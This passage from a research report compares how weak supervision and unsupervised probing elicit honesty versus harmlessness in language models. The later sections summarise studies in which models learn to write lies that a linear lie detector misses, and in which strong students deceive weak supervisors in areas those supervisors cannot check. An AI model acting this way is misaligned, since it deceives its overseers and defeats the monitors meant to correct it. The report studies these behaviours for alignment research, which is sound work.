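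Harmlessness also has an advantage in timing. Zhao and colleagues read their harm signal at the end of the user's request, before the model has written anything, so the model could use it to decide whether to answer. Bürger and colleagues read their truth signal at the end of a finished statement. By then, a model that wrote "Bhopal is in France" has already made the false claim, and representing it as false doesn't supply the correct country, India. A model could draft its answer first and use the signal to check it, but it would also have to learn to do that.

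### Wrong facts and disagreements about harm

Labeling "Bhopal is in France" as true is a mistake that anyone can check on a map. Many such mistakes come from not knowing particular names or dates. They are spread across topics and across affirmed and negated sentences, so they should behave much like random label flips. Other mistakes are systematic. People who share a popular misconception will mislabel the same statements, and weak models and tired readers may overlook a "not".

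Disagreements about harm often persist even when people know the same facts. For example, two people may disagree about whether a model should write campaign material. A rater who thinks such requests are acceptable will label every one of them safe, as in the example with eleven categories.

This does less damage when only some raters share the view. Suppose that 30% of the raters think requests in the eleventh category are fine, so 30% of its labels are "safe". With a cosine of 0.6, its requests score 96% as high as those in the other categories, compared with 88% when every rater calls them safe. With a cosine of 0.1, they score 73% as high, compared with 9%. A varied group of raters therefore limits the damage to a category that has little in common with the others, as long as most raters consider it harmful.

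People can also agree that one request is more harmful than another but disagree about how much harm is too much. This disagreement mainly moves the cut-off and leaves the direction about the same, so it barely affects AUROC. It still changes the model's behaviour, because the cut-off determines which requests the model refuses. The cut-off may be easier to place for truth, because most simple statements are either true or false, and a student may find a gap between the two groups. Harmfulness comes in degrees, so there may be no such gap.

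When people disagree about values, it is unclear what weak-to-strong generalization should achieve. The strong ceiling in PGR depends on correct labels. These exist for facts, even if they are hard to get, but for a disputed kind of request they are whatever policy the developers have chosen. Burns and colleagues assume that people can align a model well enough to do alignment research without first settling hard philosophical questions about human values, and this assumption matters much more for harmlessness than for honesty.

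A strong model's knowledge is still useful for judging harm. The model may predict more accurately than its raters whether a set of instructions would produce a working weapon, or whom a piece of software could hurt. If it departs from their labels on such questions, it may well be right, as it may be on a fact about Bhopal. But its judgment about whether to write campaign material is no better evidence of the developers' policy than the labels are, so departing from the labels there could make it less compliant with that policy.

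The mix of cases in the data is another source of systematic error. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied data with a minority group whose irrelevant features differ from the majority's, such as photographs of cows with backgrounds other than pasture. If the minority's share is the same in the supervisor's training data and in the data it labels for the student, the student always beats its supervisor, given enough weak labels. If the shares differ, the student can fail to beat its supervisor even with unlimited weak labels, and its gain tends to shrink as the squared difference between the shares grows.

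Negated statements and privacy violations could both be minorities of this kind, so the problem could affect truth as well as harm. But keeping the two shares equal may be harder for harm, because new kinds of harmful request appear as people find new uses for a model. For truth, developers can add negated statements to a dataset just by inserting "not".

Developers also can't tell from weak labels alone how much damage the errors do. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the inputs, the supervisors' labels and the resulting students are identical but the correct answers differ. The same student does better than its supervisor in one situation and worse in the other, and no amount of unlabelled data would show a developer which situation applies. A limited number of correct labels can show which it is. Developers can look up the labels for factual questions or pay experts to check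 them. They can do the same for harm when the question is what a request would lead to, but for disputed kinds of request they first have to decide which label is correct.

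## What experiments with weak labels show for honesty and harmlessness

A direct test of whether weak labels elicit honesty more easily than harmlessness would train the same strong model on both traits, using the same supervisor, equally accurate labels and the same question format. The closest experiments change at least one of these conditions along with the trait, so their results have more than one explanation.

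### Large models with small supervisors

Burns and colleagues worked on the largest scale. They trained base models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task, using models that spanned a ten-million-fold range in pretraining compute.

| Task | What the student learns to predict | PGR after ordinary training on weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | One of two labels, such as whether an answer to a science question is correct | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students |
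| Chess puzzles | The best next move | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size |
| Reward modelling | Which of two chatbot replies a person preferred | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% |

Many of the language datasets have factual answers, while people judge chatbot replies partly by whether they are harmful. But people presumably also preferred accurate and helpful replies, so the poor result for reward modelling is weak evidence about harmlessness in particular. Burns and colleagues list the difference between the language tasks and reward modelling as an open question.

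The language datasets could have allowed a fairer comparison because they include both science questions and four sets of moral judgements, such as whether an excuse is valid. But for confidentiality, the published plots replace the dataset names with randomly ordered numbers, so readers can't tell which results are for factual questions and which are for ethical ones.

Noisy test labels can't explain the low PGR for reward modelling if the noise is random. If a share e of the test labels is wrong, a model with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of

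e + (1 − 2e) a.

The noise shrinks every difference between two models by the same factor, 1 − 2e, which cancels in the PGR. Noise in the training labels could still matter, because it affects the supervisor and the strong ceiling differently.

The training method matters a great deal. Burns and colleagues improved the language results by adding a confidence loss, which trains the student partly on its own answers. The student's target for each example is

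(1 − α) × weak label + α × the student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1.

For the largest students, α, the weight on the student's own prediction, rose to 0.75 early in training. If the supervisor gives a 0.7 probability that an answer is correct and the student predicts that it is wrong, the target is 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175, so training reinforces the student's prediction. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this weighting raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

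The rounding assumes that half of the examples are positive. This suits a balanced set of true and false statements, but most requests to a chatbot are harmless, so developers would first need to estimate what share are harmful.

For reward modelling, PGR reached about 30–40% when the researchers first trained the student on the text of the conversations and then stopped the main training at the best point. Finding that point required correct labels, so developers could not use this exact method. Still, the result is close to what ordinary training achieved on the other tasks, which suggests that much of the original difference between reward modelling and those tasks came from the training procedure.

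A student might also do better on truth than on harm because its pretraining data contained more text relevant to truth, regardless of how many directions represent each. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that their models' pretraining text contained simple science questions like those in one of the datasets, which would make those answers easier to elicit. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) concludes from a theoretical analysis and experiments on hundreds of language model checkpoints that a strong model can't outperform a weak supervisor without pretraining.

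### Toxicity in GPT-2

The pilot study by Ye and colleagues tested harm more directly, but only in old and very small models. Besides the safety classification task, where PGR was 0.181, they measured how toxic the models' own writing was. The models continued sentences taken from the web, and an automatic scorer rated the continuations from 0 to 1. The weak model averaged 0.259, the student trained on the weak model's output 0.222, and a student trained on the original non-toxic text 0.200. Lower is better here, so

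PGR = (0.222 − 0.259) / (0.200 − 0.259) ≈ 0.63.

Ye and colleagues give 0.373, which is the share of the gap that remained.

The two harm tasks in Ye and colleagues' study have PGRs of 0.18 and 0.63. The difference could come from the tasks, since one requires a label and the other a piece of text. With this much variation between harm tasks, comparing a single PGR for harmlessness with a single PGR for honesty would mean little. The study included no truth task.

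Another problem with their safety data is that a model could partly separate the unsafe prompts from the safe ones by style, because the unsafe prompts came from two existing benchmarks and ChatGPT wrote the safe ones.

GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model, may be too small to have the representations this report discusses, since Orgad and colleagues found no separable harmful output even in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The pilot shows little more than that weak labels can slightly improve harm-related behaviour in small models.

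### Searching for truth without labels

If a concept is prominent enough in a model's activations, researchers might find it without labels. Searching this way removes the supervisor's errors from the experiment, so it is a useful test of the claim about salience.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way to fit a linear probe without labels. Researchers take a question, such as whether Bhopal is in India, and make two versions, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". They record the activations for both and subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and likewise for "No", so that the probe can't just detect the last word. The probe turns each activation into a number between 0 and 1. Calling these numbers p₊ for "Yes" and p₋ for "No", training minimizes

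(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term is small when p₊ and p₋ add up to about 1, as the probabilities of opposite answers should. The second term is small when at least one of them is near 0, which penalizes answering 0.5 every time. For p₊ = 0.9 and p₋ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two answers of 0.5 give 0.25.

Reversing every answer a probe gives doesn't change its loss, so researchers need one or a few labels to decide which end of its output means "true". The larger problem is that many features other than truth also take opposite values in the two versions of a prompt. Suppose each prompt mentions that Alice believes one of the answers. If she believes "Yes", the "Yes" version agrees with her and the "No" version doesn't, so a probe for agreement with Alice has as low a loss as a probe for truth.

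Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that contrast-consistent search (CCS) can easily find a direction that tracks agreement with a character in the prompt, or the presence of irrelevant added words, instead of correctness, as Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) recount in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. This kind of search can therefore miss a model's truth direction even if the model has a single one that works everywhere.

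Canavan and colleagues then tested a wider range of methods on Llama-3.1-8B. Some, like CCS, used no labels. Others used correct labels from an easy task, comparing the sizes of numbers, in the hope that the probe would also work on harder tasks. In the first test, they took school maths problems with one correct and one incorrect solution and added an irrelevant feature to one of the two at random. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with that solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. The loss was mostly under 5 points with extra punctuation and under 2 with a change of tense.

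In a second test, the models judged political comments that had unrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked about correctness, the predictions of nearly every method still matched political leaning better than correctness. This is a bad sign for eliciting honesty on political questions, though the result may be partly because an 8-billion-parameter model doesn't know whether many of these comments are true.

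A third test compared two kinds of offensive content, toxicity and sexual explicitness. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, nearly every method produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. Some kinds of harm can thus be more salient than others, so a method might elicit one and miss another.

### Harm judged as a question of truth

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, applied CCS to harm. They wrote pairs of harmful and safe statements. Some pairs made contrasting claims, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields", and others consisted of a statement and its negation. They added "Yes" and "No" to each statement and fitted a CCS probe at every layer of 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters.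 They then checked whether the probe separated the safe statements from the harmful ones.

In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the probe was at least 75% accurate in 28% of the layers, compared with only 1.6% in smaller models. Accuracy was higher in models trained to follow instructions or detect harm, so some of the signal may come from that training.

Sadiekh and colleagues also measured whether a probe accepts both statements in a pair or rejects both. If p₊ and p₋ are the scores for the safe statement and q₊ and q₋ those for the harmful one, their contradiction index is

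p₊q₊ + p₋q₋.

The index is 0 when the probe fully accepts one statement and fully rejects the other, and 0.5 when all four scores are 0.5. In the larger models, the median index among layers with at least 75% accuracy was 0.41, so even in these layers the scores were often closer to undecided than to a clear answer. Replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" made the index much worse, evidence that the probe responds to the meaning of the negation.

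However, these results may not concern harm, because the harmful statement about women is also false and the safe one is true. A probe that detects whether the model accepts a statement as true would separate the pair without using any representation of harm. To distinguish harm from falsehood, researchers would need harmful statements that are true, such as accurate instructions for making a weapon, and harmless statements that are false, such as "Bhopal is in France".

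The same ambiguity could be used to elicit judgements about harm. Canavan and colleagues asked whether sequences of computer commands were malicious, and applied a probe trained only on true and false number comparisons. With Llama-3.1-70B, the probe ranked malicious sequences above safe ones with an AUROC of 0.87. The other elicitation methods all scored 0.75 or lower when at least 99% of their unlabelled training examples were safe, as they might be in practice.

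This weakens the argument that harm must be harder to elicit because it has more directions. If someone rephrases a question about harm as a true-or-false statement, such as "these commands are malicious", the model may be able to answer it along a shared truth direction. The method's performance depended on the model, though. With Llama-3.1-8B the AUROC was only 0.67, and CCS trained on a balanced set could reach 0.75. The result also covers only recognizing harm, and whether commands are malicious is closer to a factual question than whether a model should write campaign material.

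For disputed questions, elicitation may give a misleadingly clear answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to maths problems with political value judgements, which have no agreed truth value. A good method would give extreme scores to the maths and middling scores to the politics. The researchers measured the share of the variance in the scores that came from the maths, where 50% means that the two sets contributed equally. Every method stayed below 60%, including some that separated correct from incorrect maths solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. A developer who used such a method to decide which requests are harmful could mistake the model's leanings for knowledge.

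### Truthfulness and helpfulness in one model

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) elicited both truthfulness and a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness from the same model, Llama 3 70B. Its method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), has the model label its own training examples. ICM starts with a few random labels, picks another example, and gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given all the others. It then fixes contradictions, such as two different answers to one question both labelled true. It keeps the new label if the whole set has become more predictable and consistent, and sometimes even if it hasn't, to avoid getting stuck.

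The truthfulness experiments used TruthfulQA, a set of questions about misconceptions, and the model judged whether an answer was correct. The harmlessness experiments used pairs of chatbot replies from Alpaca, and the model judged whether one reply was "more helpful and harmless" than the other. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on the pairs.

| Source of the labels | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
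| None, a prompt only | about 60% | about 50% |
| CCS probe | 63.0% | 53.0% |
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 65.2% |
| One human judgement per example | – | 65.5% |
| ICM | 90.9% | 68.0% |
| Correct labels | 92.0% | – |

ICM is 23 points more accurate on truthfulness than on harmlessness, but Wen and colleagues report that it matched training on the best available labels for both tasks. The gap is therefore mostly a difference between the tasks' ceilings, the accuracy reached with those labels. By PGR, which measures performance relative to the ceiling, neither trait was clearly harder to elicit, so the gap isn't good support for the contrast.

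Noisy labels could account for much of that. The Alpaca test labels come from a majority vote among four people. If the vote were wrong at random 20% of the time, a model that was right 80% of the time would score 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, and a perfect model would score 80%.

Alpaca also involves comparing two long replies, while the other task involves judging a single claim. Alpaca never scores harmlessness alone, and in many pairs harmlessness hardly matters. In the example Wen and colleagues give, a user asks for a sudoku puzzle.

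One result does favour the contrast. Without the rule against contradictions, ICM nearly always gave every Alpaca example the same label, but on TruthfulQA this was rare and accuracy fell only moderately. Truthfulness was apparently prominent enough for the model to find a coherent set of labels without the rule. But the task format might also explain the difference.

Wen and colleagues, however, used ICM to judge which reply in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained a reward model on these judgements and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained a second assistant using human labels made for commercial training, and scored both with a separate reward model from Claude 4 Opus. The assistant trained without human labels scored higher on safety and chat but lower on maths and coding, which have the most clear-cut answers. The researchers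 suspect that the human labels were especially good for maths and coding. Biases in the scoring model may also have affected the results, and none of the scores measured honesty separately.

ICM fails when nothing leads the model to favor the concept that its developers want. Wen and colleagues tested ICM on an invented preference for poems that mention the sun, asking the model only which of two poems was better, and it did no better than chance. A developer's policy on a disputed kind of request may be just as hard for a model to infer, but developers can describe their policy in the prompt, which the researchers deliberately didn't do for the poems.

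Matching the accuracy of truth and harm labels would not be enough to make them equally useful, because the kind of error matters too. Wen and colleagues flipped correct labels at random until they were as inaccurate as ICM's, and models prompted with the flipped labels did worse than models prompted with ICM's. A prompt holds few examples (160 for Alpaca), so random errors have little chance to average out. Burns and colleagues found the opposite with probes trained on a supervisor's labels, where random errors did less damage.

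### Models trained to give wrong answers

Weak supervisors make systematic errors, and a strong model may learn to repeat them. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether the truth can still be read from the activations of a model that has learned such errors. They trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a fixed kind of mistake when it contained "Bob". In addition problems, for example, the model accepted a sum for Bob if the first digit was one too high.

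They then trained probes with correct labels on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. This is a stricter test than training separate probes for truthful and deceptive instructions, as Long and colleagues did, because these probes never see an example in which the model answers wrongly.

The researchers also used a version of PGR, which here measures how much of the gap between two AUROCs a probe recovers. The lower AUROC, 0.53 on average, is for a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers, and the upper, 0.87, is for a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best kind of probe recovered 75% of this gap, for an AUROC of about 0.79. CCS recovered 54% when fitted to Alice's easy questions but only 15% when fitted to all the questions. With Bob's questions included, it may sometimes have found the answer the model was about to give instead of the true one.

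These experiments support the claim that a model can keep a usable representation of truth after learning to say something else. Probes worked best in the middle layers and were less predictable in later ones. However, the supervisor's labels were correct but covered only easy questions, and about half of the tasks were arithmetic. Mallen and colleagues did not run a version for harm, which would require a model that misjudges, say, privacy violations when Bob asks, and a probe trained on easy cases of other kinds of harm.

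### Rewarding a model for lies that escape detection

Reading the truth from a model is only part of making it honest. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied whether a lie detector can help weak supervisors train an honest model. They built 65,000 examples, each with a prompt containing some facts, a user's question about one of them, and two replies, one truthful and one that contradicts the prompt. In one example, a company's log records that its app recommended unsuitable content to children. The finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive reply is that nothing has.

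The imagined raters prefer the deceptive reply unless the detector flags it. The detector is a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, trained with correct labels on 5% of the examples. An undetected lie earns a reward of 2, a truthful reply 1, and a detected lie −1.

If the detector catches a share c of lies, a model that lies without regard to the detector earns

2(1 − c) − c = 2 − 3c

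on average, which is less than the 1 for telling the truth whenever c is above a third. But a model that learns which lies the detector misses can earn 2 every time. The incentive to lie therefore never disappears, however accurate the detector is, as long as some lies get past it and the model can find them.

The results depended on how freely the model could search for such lies. With GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own replies and learns from their rewards, deception rates could exceed 85%, but they stayed low if the detector caught enough lies or if a strong penalty kept the model close to its starting point. With DPO, which learns from a fixed set of preferred and rejected replies, deception rates were below 25% at realistic detector accuracy.

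The detector always read the original model's activations, not those of the model being trained. The deceptive models therefore couldn't have evaded it by changing how they represented truth internally, and had instead learned to write lies that it didn't detect. A general truth direction wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because training pushes the model toward any lies that the direction still misses.

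Only this experiment uses a representation of truth to help label training data for an honest model, so it is closely relevant to the step from judging truth to behaving honestly. It did not compare honesty with harmlessness, though, and Meta had already trained the starting model to be honest. The penalty that kept the model near its starting point therefore preserved honesty from earlier training, and might do much less for a base model.

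*Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) examines whether a strong student behaves well in areas its weak supervisor knows about but misbehaves in areas only the student understands, when misbehaving earns a higher reward on a conflicting goal. Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict like this. The study reports that this deception increases as the capability gap grows. A supervisor who can't assess a request may see a harmful answer as simply helpful, much as a rater who doesn't know the facts may take a lie for a good answer. To compare honesty with harmlessness under these conditions, researchers would have to make the reward for the wrong behaviour equally large for both and hide the same share of cases from the supervisor.
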